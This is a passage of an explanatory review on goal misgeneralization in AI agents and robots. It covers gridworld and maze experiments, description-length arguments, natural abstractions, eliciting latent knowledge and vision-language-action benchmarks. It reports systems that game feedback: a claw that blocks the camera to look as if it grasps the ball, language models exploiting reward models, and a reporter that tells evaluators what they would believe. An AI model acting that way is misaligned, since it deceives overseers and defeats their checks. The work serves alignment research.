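Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns one point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield when caught, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points, so a good agent collects them while there are still monsters and then switches to apples.

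The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step ones. Monsters are nearly always present for the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster after those first 25 steps, but they kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which include periods without monsters, removed the problem almost entirely.

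The agents with short training had received points for collecting apples but never for shields. Their experience therefore contained the information that distinguishes the two goals, but training had put little pressure on them to use it. These agents still collected some apples, so the result was a matter of degree.

Both experiments are early demonstrations with small networks that learned a game from scratch, and the researchers chose conditions likely to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how common the problem is. But they also found one case that nobody had designed, in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, although it could observe its own score.

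### A better predictor with the wrong goal

Better training data might make a robot worse if it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will also plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

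Suppose the robot's reward model gives a point for any glass that reaches the dishwasher, and at each of ten dinners the robot tries to take a glass someone is still drinking from. With a poor world model, it fumbles seven times and takes three glasses. After pretraining on video of people handling glasses, it fumbles once and takes nine. The robot has become more skilled, so it succeeds more often at something nobody wanted it to do.

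Ngo and colleagues argue this but report no experiment testing it. They also treat the bias in the reward model as fixed. If the reward model uses a representation learned from the same video, better video might help it distinguish a finished glass from an unfinished one, which could reduce its bias. The net effect of video therefore depends on how much it improves each model.

### Counting the length of a goal

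Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in every training situation. They prove that if the training method does not favor some agents over others among those that do well in such an environment, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal outside the training situations.

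That result shows only what could happen. Real training methods are biased toward some goals, as the yellow gem shows, and one proposal is that they favor goals that are short to state in the model's own concepts. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training, when the proxy uses simpler features. The theory of Marty and colleagues, in which a network learns the rule with the lowest total description length, implies a similar bias, because when two goals fit the training data equally well, their totals differ only by the length of the goals themselves.

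A simple version of the proposal gives each goal a weight of

2^(−L),

where L is the number of bits needed to state the goal using the features the model already has. Each extra bit halves the weight. A text-heavy model has had to predict the word "finished" in countless descriptions of meals, so it may have a feature that a goal can refer to directly. A video-heavy model might have to assemble the same idea from the level of the wine, the diner's posture and how long ago she last drank. For a physical goal, such as stacking plates so that they won't slide, the advantage could be reversed. With invented lengths:

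| Goal | Text-heavy model | Video-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: put away what people have finished with | 12 bits | 20 bits |
| Proxy: empty the table | 15 bits | 10 bits |
| *Which goal is favoured* | Intended, 8 to 1 | Proxy, 1,024 to 1 |
| Intended: stack the plates so that they won't slide | 19 bits | 9 bits |
| Proxy: stack the plates in order of size | 14 bits | 13 bits |
| *Which goal is favoured* | Proxy, 32 to 1 | Intended, 16 to 1 |

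In the first comparison, the odds for the text-heavy model are 2⁻¹² / 2⁻¹⁵ = 2³ = 8. The same video that leads the robot to ignore the diner also makes it stack plates properly. If the argument is right, whether video makes a goal better or worse depends on what the goal is about.

A small amount of the right data can outweigh odds of 1,024 to 1, which correspond to only 10 bits. Suppose that each training dinner with someone still drinking counts one bit against the proxy, because the proxy mispredicts the reward there. Ten such dinners would cancel the proxy's advantage, and 20 would put the intended goal ahead by 1,024 to 1. The CoinRun result fits this, since 2% of 100,000 levels is only about 2,000. The length of a goal should therefore matter most in situations the trainers didn't think to include.

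### Problems with the argument

The number of bits needed to state a goal depends on the language used. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes any length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But that amount could easily be hundreds of bits, and the conclusion about the diner depends on a gap of 10 bits. Someone who chose the language after watching the robot could explain whatever it did, just as a free choice of error measure can make rate-distortion theory fit almost any code.

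To make a real prediction, a researcher would have to choose a measure for comparing the goals before training the robot. One option is to count how many labelled scenes a small probe needs to learn to recognise when each goal has been met. This count measures how easy each concept is to learn from the representation, which may be closer to what matters than any formal description length.

A more serious problem is that gradient descent may not favour goals with short descriptions. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic used the same image features and learned from the same reward, yet they learned different proxies. If the features and the reward determined which goal was shortest, and training favoured the shortest goal, the two should have learned the same one. Benjamin and colleagues found that what a network learns first depends on how common and how variable a feature is, and neither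 property is the same as the number of bits needed to describe the feature.

How often an agent makes progress toward a goal can also affect whether it learns that goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where each chest used up one key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. "Collect keys" isn't obviously shorter than "open chests". The researchers suggest that the agent learned it partly because it had more opportunities to pick up keys, and so made progress toward that goal more often.

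Another maze experiment suggests that the arithmetic about dinners shouldn't be taken literally. When the cheese an agent was meant to find was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, even in training. The agent still relied on the corner until the region was quite large. An agent can evidently keep a goal that training has made easy to learn, despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

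The argument is therefore more useful for generating hypotheses than for calculating odds. Its most plausible claim is that a goal is easier to learn when the model already represents what the goal refers to.

### Whether different minds share concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide range of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If it is true, an AI trained on video should end up with most of the concepts that people have, and should be able to describe human goals fairly briefly using those concepts. The hypothesis's main advocate is John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher.

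Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a concept Λ that summarises what they have in common. Λ is a *natural latent* if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The first condition is that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The second is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature. Measuring either region gives this temperature, which accounts for everything the detailed states of the two regions have in common.

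Suppose another mind makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but uses a different summary. Anything that can be worked out from each part separately is shared between them, so the other mind's summary must also contain it. Natural latents are the only concepts guaranteed to be recoverable from any such summary. The other mind could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its summary, so Λ is guaranteed to be recoverable only if each part alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

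If two short clips show the same dinner, either one reveals that the tablecloth is red, so the colour meets the second condition. Whether the diner means to finish her wine often doesn't meet it, because one clip may show only a woman talking beside a half-full glass. Even if two models predict the clips equally well, the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the diner's intention translates between them, though they might still share the concept. A text-trained and a video-trained model also don't meet the theorem's starting assumption, since they observe different things and needn't make the same predictions.

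The strongest opposition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be disastrous by default. He thinks a very accurate model may divide up the world in ways that people would find utterly alien. For example, it might correctly predict everything that happens at a dinner by tracking physical quantities that don't correspond to plates, people or wishes. Expressing "what she has finished with" in terms of those quantities might take an enormous number of bits.

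Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, agrees with Yudkowsky that it would be very bad if human concepts took long descriptions to express in an AI's internal language. Trainers would then need great precision to give the AI a goal based on those concepts, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right that AIs will represent human concepts this way.

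Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an AI may well share human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. He expects AI and human concepts to agree less about what one can do with things, and least when the concepts depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He places human values in this last group.

If Yudkowsky is right, video should help a robot share people's concepts of glasses and liquids. Concepts such as "graspable" could still differ between a human and a robot with a suction gripper, and training on embodied data might widen that difference. The experiments on representations are partly consistent with this, because video and text models agree on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions. Nobody has yet shown that the disagreement grows in the order Yudkowsky expects.

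The exchange also shows that sharing a concept with an AI isn't enough to ensure that the AI adopts it as a goal. Yudkowsky doubts that current training can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even one that can be stated briefly in the AI's concepts. Wentworth, the main defender of natural abstractions, replied that he doesn't expect it to either, and that his hopes rest on other methods.

### From human concepts to human goals

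Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this point on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *If AIs are trained on human data*, they ask whether such training gives an AI more reason to care about the things people care about, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They accept that human data makes human-like concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, and that concepts with short words in its "mental dictionary" may become mixed up with whatever drives its behaviour. But they expect the result to be a tangle of drives only loosely related to what people mean by kindness or friendship. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is vastly easier but still hopeless.

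Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives more weight to the concepts that AIs share with humans. People who expect AIs to develop alien goals often point to evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced creatures that want food and love. Carlsmith notes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive. An AI trained on human writing does have concepts of honesty and harm, which training can use.

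Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives. His main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that strange motives aren't necessarily catastrophic. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would make on specially altered pictures, yet they handle many ordinary new pictures well. To argue for disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that an AI's goals will go wrong in the situations that matter, and in a way that leads it to seize power. Carlsmith thinks they haven't shown this, though he accepts that small differences become more dangerous when an AI searches hard for extreme options.

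The dispute is therefore largely about how precise a goal has to be. The table-clearing robot needs only a rough concept of "finished", because if it makes a mistake, someone loses half a glass of wine. A powerful planner, however, can search a huge number of plans for one that fits an imprecise concept literally but not as intended. Neither side has evidence that settles how precise such a planner's goals must be.

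An experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates how loosely concepts and goals can be connected, even in text. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which it had to ask the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the answer once it knows the values of all the variables. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher typically asked a question such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the sum, and the prompt stated the goal, but it followed the pattern in the examples. Gopher is an old model, so current ones may well avoid this mistake.

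An agent can also acquire human goals by copying human behaviour, as Byrnes argues language models do. A robot could learn by imitation to leave glasses alone without having a short description of what "finished" means. Description length would then matter mainly if later training on rewards replaced the copied habit.

### What the model knows and what people would believe

Even if a model has good concepts, its outputs may not reveal what it has inferred. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many mechanisms, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The AI's model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a planner searches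 for actions that lead to videos that look good.

Some of the actions might let a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the model must in some form have worked out that something would interfere with the camera. The same may be true of much simpler models. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Gerlach's notice for a talk by Christiano, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

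The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
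- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but they differ when a plan fools the camera, which is when people need the answer. If people mislabel any of the training cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

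Christiano and colleagues consider whether a preference for simplicity would favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator may be shorter, because it only needs to locate a few concepts, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. However, the translator's length depends on how the prediction model represents the vault. Suppose the human simulator always takes 1,000 bits. The translator might take 100 bits if the prediction model has a variable for the diamond's location, but 5,000 if it represents the vault atom by atom. In the second case, a preference for simplicity would select the human simulator. The natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore relevant to whether a model learns to report honestly, as well as to which goals it learns.

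Training on text could favor either the direct translator or the human simulator. It could give the model features closer to human concepts, which would shorten the direct translator. But a language model has also learned in detail what people would say about a scene, so a reporter built on one already contains most of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the reporter would have to learn that model of people itself. A robot that combines a video model with a language model might describe a dinner fluently because it is translating what the video model represents, or because it is predicting what a person would say.

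Friedl and colleagues state this worry as a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. Suppose the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any particular agent among those that do well in training, it may produce one that reports what the evaluators would believe. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every agent that does well enough will report the evaluators' beliefs instead of its own.

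The theorem shows that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, or that favour the direct translator for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables. The problem would be harder if the agent used concepts alien to its developers.

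### Goals given in pictures and goals given in words

The vault suggests that goals specified through vision may be easier to satisfy in the wrong way than goals stated in text. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which people trained a system to grab a ball with a claw by giving it feedback on what they could see. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like it was grasping the ball, and people mistakenly rewarded it.

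A planner that works toward a picture of a cleared table has a similar weakness. A glass under the table matches the picture as well as one in the dishwasher, while the sentence "put the finished glasses in the dishwasher" rules out leaving it under the table. A written goal can also include why something matters and cover times and places that no single picture shows.

However, a similar problem occurs with text. Ngo and colleagues point out that language models trained on human feedback often learn to produce text that the learned reward model scores very highly but people rate badly. Neither their examples nor the vault compares the same goal given in text and in visual form, so they don't establish that vision is worse. They show that an agent can exploit a gap between an outcome and the evidence trainers use to judge it.

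For the table-clearing robot, how trainers check the result may therefore matter more than the form of the instruction. If they use only a camera above the table to check whether the robot followed the sentence about the dishwasher, it can earn the point by hiding a glass in a drawer. Adding a camera inside the dishwasher would prevent this, but the robot could still earn the point by loading a glass that someone hadn't finished.

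## Testing whether video training changes the goals agents pursue

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies an agent's video pretraining and then measures which goal the agent pursues. Several groups have varied the video or the way a robot learns from it, but they scored only how often the robot completed its task, so a robot that drops the glass gets the same score as one that carefully puts away the wrong glass. Other groups have tested what robots do when an instruction conflicts with habit, but they did not vary the video.

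### Experiments that vary video training

VLA-JEPA reports the closest experiment, which compares two versions of a robot policy that predicts video only during training. One was pretrained on 76,000 robot recordings, and the other on the same recordings plus 220,000 clips of people handling objects. Adding the human clips raised success from 96.1% to 97.2% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and from 62.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera, lighting, layout, wording and other conditions. On a simulated Google robot, success fell from 78.4% to 65.2%. VLA-JEPA concludes that human video mostly makes existing skills more robust. The version without human clips was also influenced by video, because it learned to predict V-JEPA 2's codes.

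Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, compared six ways of connecting predicted video to actions, eight visual codes and four training objectives, holding the rest of the model fixed each time. On familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid, training only to copy recorded actions worked best. On LIBERO-Plus, adding video generation to copying raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. The best schedule reached 83.2% by adding two further objectives that relate actions to their effects in the last fifth of training. Video generation raised success by 13 points when the camera moved but did not help when the layout changed, which suggests that it improved the agent's perception more than it changed its goal.

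They also altered the future that some of these models predict while choosing an action. Mixing noise into its content changed the actions by less than 1%, but reversing its order cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. A robot that copies its own predictions should pursue whatever it predicts. If the content hardly matters, the predicted video may guide the timing of movements more than the choice of outcome. But noise doesn't depict a different goal, so a more direct test would swap in a predicted future where a different object moves, then see which object the robot picks up.

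Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, compared three models that all started from the same video generator. They differed in what the part that predicts video could learn from the robot's actions. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| What the video part receives in training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboCasa365 |
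|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | 92.5 | 53.4 | 28.3 |
| Actions blurred by noise | 92.6 | 52.5 | |
| A mixture that includes the true actions | 95.0 | 59.3 | 36.7 |

Learning what specified actions do to a scene appears to improve a policy, but the mix of training examples matters. When Su and colleagues halved the share of examples in which the model had to generate a whole sequence of actions, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 59% to 38%, while the accuracy of the predicted video barely changed. Two agents can therefore predict video about equally well but behave very differently. The likely cause here is lost skill, since the weaker agent had less practice generating whole action sequences, which the test required.

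Pretraining can greatly affect an agent's skill. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a policy built on a pretrained video generator completed about 97.5% of LIBERO tasks. The same network starting from random weights completed 71% or 84%, depending on what else it learned to predict. Researchers could not usefully compare the goals of two agents that differ this much in skill. However, the team's best policy built on a vision-language model scored 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, and its best policy built on an image generator scored 80.0%. The team warns that such results can't be attributed to pretraining because the architectures differ, but the scores suggest that researchers could match agents with different pretraining for skill.

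### When the instruction and the scene disagree

Robot recordings often pair each scene with a single task. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot picking up the soup can, the goals "follow the instruction" and "pick up the soup can" fit the data equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, with an instruction in place of the coin.

Instructions can contribute little to a robot policy's score. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions had a 44.6% success rate on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that had them.

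Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three vision-language-action models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the requested task, then did the same for the task it had learned in that scene. The results, in per cent:

| Model | Touched requested object | Finished requested task | Touched old object | Finished old task |
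|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5 finished the old task 93% as often as it touched the old object, but finished the requested task only 43% as often as it touched the requested one. It therefore had two problems. It usually pursued the old task, and when it did reach for the new object it often lacked the skill to finish. Removing the old object from one set of scenes doubled the three models' average success on the requested tasks, from 20% to 40%, so some of the missing skill had been there all along.

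Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction without retraining the original policy. They computed one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerated the difference:

action = a(without) + ω × [a(with) − a(without)],

with ω greater than 1. In the better version, a separately trained policy that never saw instructions supplied a(without). For π0.5, the method raised completion of requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completion of old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. The second change is almost three times the first, so weakening the old habit often left a robot that finished neither task.

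A few demonstrations can have a larger effect. After training on 20 demonstrations of its usual task on a real robot, π0.5 never put a cup in the basket. Adding two demonstrations of the cup task raised its success to 8 of 10 trials. For another target, it succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials after two demonstrations.

The cleanest separation of skill from goal comes from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene, the type of movement and the destination the same, and changed only which visible object the instruction named. The robots had learned to handle every one of these objects in training. "Went for" means a committed approach or an attempt to pick the object up, and the figures are again percentages:

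| Model | Built on | Went for requested object | Finished with it | Went for old object | Finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Vision-language model | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Vision-language model | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Video generator | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Video generator | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |

π0.5 finished the task about 88% of the time when it went for the requested object, compared with 80% when it went for the old one, so a lack of skill with the requested object can't explain its choices. On real robots, π0.5 went for the old object in 81% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 94%.

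The policies did encode the new instruction. Linear probes could accurately recover the requested object from their internal representations, and replacing the instruction with a random sentence usually lowered success. Yet the robots seldom acted on the request, which is strong evidence that a policy can represent the right goal while its behaviour serves another one.

However, it is poor evidence about video. Both kinds of robot failed, probably because of the robot recordings they had in common. The two language-based models also differ more from each other than GR00T N1.7 does from either video-based model.

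### Robots built on video and robots built on language

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the video model inside a world-action model has learned how scenes change but not how to follow language. If this is also true of the finished robot, video-based robots should competently perform the wrong task more often than language-based ones.

Success rates can't show whether video training changes an agent's goals, even on tests of language. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects results for LIBERO-Plus in which LingBot-VA and π0.5 score 86.4% and 85.6% when instructions are reworded. Yet LingBot-VA almost never switched objects in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A robot that ignores its instructions can still score well when they are reworded, so a high score doesn't show that it follows them. The same objection applies to VLA-JEPA, whose score under reworded instructions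 rose from 73% to 85% with human video.

Yu and colleagues, who built OpenWAM, found no substantial gap in overall success between the two kinds of robot. World-action models did better in familiar conditions, and vision-language-action models did better in unfamiliar ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-WAM*, fine-tuned π0 and the video-based Fast-WAM on the same 1,370 real-robot demonstrations. They tested both on tasks where the scene alone doesn't reveal what to do, such as handing over an egg or putting it on a plate. In familiar scenes, π0 completed 30% of the tasks and Fast-WAM 77%. With extra objects on the table, the figures fell to 7% and 47%. These results suggest that Fast-WAM follows instructions better, but π0 was so unreliable in familiar scenes that many of its failures may have come from mishandling objects rather than misunderstanding instructions.

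Liu and colleagues report that the video-based robots mostly confused similar-looking objects, whereas π0 also often confused handing an object over with putting it down. The first error is about which object to move, while the second is about what to achieve with it. They give no counts, and the robots' earlier training differed in several ways, so the difference is only suggestive.

In real-robot trials run by its developers, *VLA-JEPA* tended to grasp objects that didn't match the command but rarely moved beyond the arm's safety limits. π0.5 reached for the right object more accurately but often exceeded those limits. A success rate alone would not distinguish between these problems.

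*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) measured how far seven policies moved objects they were supposed to leave alone. Six of the policies completed 95% to 98% of their LIBERO tasks, so their skill was fairly similar. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, moved these objects by 0.011 simulator units on average, and VLA-JEPA by 0.030. The three policies without video prediction moved them by 0.21 to 0.23, but so did FastWAM, another world-action model. The robots did not have to choose between goals, and a steadier arm would also disturb fewer objects.

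*MESA* (2026) provides the best hint that pretraining affects which task a robot does. This benchmark counts completing the wrong task separately from completing nothing. It reports that the pretraining recipe has an outsize effect on how well robots follow language, especially with kinds of object missing from the robot training. GR00T-N1.6, whose vision-language part was frozen during training, did consistently well there. This result supports protecting what a robot learned from language, but the benchmark does not isolate the effect of video.

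Later training can easily hide such an effect. *CAST* (2025) compares otherwise identical policies trained with and without extra labels that describe other actions the robot could have taken in the same scene. When there were several plausible objects on the table, the extra labels doubled the success rate. A comparison between robots trained mostly on text and robots trained mostly on video must therefore use the same robot data and labels for both.

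### The missing experiment

For the table-clearing robot, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Pretrain several models on a text-heavy mixture and several on a video-heavy one, with the same controls as for comparing representations and different random starting weights for each model.
2. Turn all of them into robots in the same way, since each of the four common ways of building an agent puts the goal in a different place. Use the same instruction, robot recordings and reward.
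3. Train them only at tables where everyone has finished and left, so that "empty the table" and "put away what people have finished with" earn the same reward.
4. Check their skill at new tables where the two goals still agree, including some where a diner sits beside an empty glass.
5. Put them at tables where a diner is still drinking, and record whether the robot goes for that glass.
6. Repeat the experiment with another pair of goals and a different reward.

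The fourth step distinguishes a changed goal from a loss of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar check on simulated agents. For agents that earn little reward, it measures whether they still perform well where the intended and unintended goals agree, and whether they score well on the unintended goal where the two differ.

Matching the groups for skill can make their training unequal. If the video-heavy robots learn to handle glasses sooner, stopping both groups at 90% success gives the text-heavy robots more training on the reward, which could itself change their goals. Giving both groups the same amount of training would instead leave the video-heavy robots more skilful. The researchers should make both comparisons and trust a difference that appears in both.

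Researchers should count only competent episodes, but how they define competence can create a false difference between the groups. Suppose the robots in each group leave the glass in 50 of 100 episodes and reach for it in the other 50, but one group drops it in 25 of those attempts. If the researchers exclude every episode with a dropped glass, that group appears to leave the glass in 50 of 75 episodes, or 67%, compared with 50% for the other group. They can avoid this error by judging competence from how the robot handles the plates, and its goal from which glass it approaches.

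The second reward shows whether any effect depends on what the goal is about. The researchers could reward stacks of plates during training that are both stable and in order of size, then test with odd plates whose stable stacks are not in order of size. If the argument about short descriptions is right, text-heavy robots will do better on finished meals and video-heavy robots on stable stacks. That result would be good evidence that pretraining makes particular goals easier to learn. If one group does worse on both, a hidden difference in skill becomes a more likely explanation.

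Researchers could run a smaller version first. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to pursue objects with a particular colour and shape, in one stage or two, and tries to predict which objects they will choose in new mazes. Researchers could add a video stage before the rewards, using some videos in which colour predicts how objects move and others in which shape does. If agents given identical rewards then preferred whichever feature had predicted movement in their videos, the videos would have changed their goals. Using small networks would also make it practical to train dozens of agents.

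### Counting training runs

Suppose, to invent a result, that the text-heavy robots pursue the intended goal in 60% of 200 test episodes and the video-heavy robots in 45%. Treating every episode as independent, the standard error of the 15-point difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 25 points, which looks like a clear effect.

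But suppose that those 200 episodes came from five training runs per group, with 40 episodes each, and that the runs' percentages within a group have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is now

15 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 9.5 points.

Because the spread is estimated from only ten runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.31. The interval becomes about −7 to 37 points, which includes zero, so the same percentages are compatible with no effect.

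The second calculation is the right one because the claim is about a way of training robots, and each run is one trial of it. All 40 episodes from a run share the same weights. Suppose chance events early in training give each robot a goal that makes it either always take the glass or always leave it. With one run per group, 200 episodes per group could show a difference of 100 percentage points entirely by chance. More episodes would only confirm how those two robots behave.

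More episodes per run would help a little. With 40 episodes, chance variation among episodes produces a spread of about 8 points between runs. Removing that variation would reduce the total spread from 15 points to about 13, and the interval would still extend from about −4 to 34. More runs would help much more. With a spread of 15 points, about 17 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

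Each run also has to begin with pretraining. Fine-tuning one text-heavy model and one video-heavy model five times each would show how those two models behave, but either might be unusual for its kind. Repeating only the test provides even weaker evidence. *Faster-WAM* reports three evaluation runs of its own method, which indicate how repeatable its scores are but not how much a newly trained model's scores would differ.

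### How the test could mislead

Even with enough runs, a difference in how often the robots take the glass could have causes other than a changed goal. Most of them leave traces:

| What might be happening | How it would show |
|---|---|
| One group is clumsier | It also does worse where both goals call for the same actions |
| The robot avoids people | It leaves a seated diner's empty glass as well as a half-full one |
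| The robot ignores its instruction | Naming a different task in the same scene changes nothing |
| One group had more training on the reward | The gap disappears when both have had the same amount |
| Dropping failed episodes skews the count | The groups lose different numbers of episodes, and the gap shrinks when all of them count |
| Any extra training would have had this effect | Pretraining on scrambled video produces the same gap |

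The control with scrambled video is worth running because, in the robot performance experiment described earlier, scrambled prediction targets gave π0.5 part of the benefit that real ones did.

The result is harder to interpret when a robot can't tell whether anyone is using the glass. It will treat full and empty glasses alike, and a probe will fail to separate them. Such a robot couldn't have pursued the intended goal, so video has affected its behaviour through its representation. The researchers could train all the robots to recognise unfinished drinks, without rewarding them for leaving any, and repeat the test to see whether such robots still favour the unintended goal once they can tell the difference.

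Bad predictions can also make an agent appear to have bad goals. *AnyGoal* (2026) finds that world models often predict poorly when behaviour serves a new goal, even if training covered the individual situations and actions. A robot that plans with such a model might try to reach around the wine but knock it over, or take the glass because it wrongly predicts that the diner will hand it over. In a simulator, the researchers can replace the learned world model with the simulator's own rules and let the robot plan again. If it now leaves the glass, its predictions were at fault, but if it still takes the glass, the problem is how it scores outcomes.
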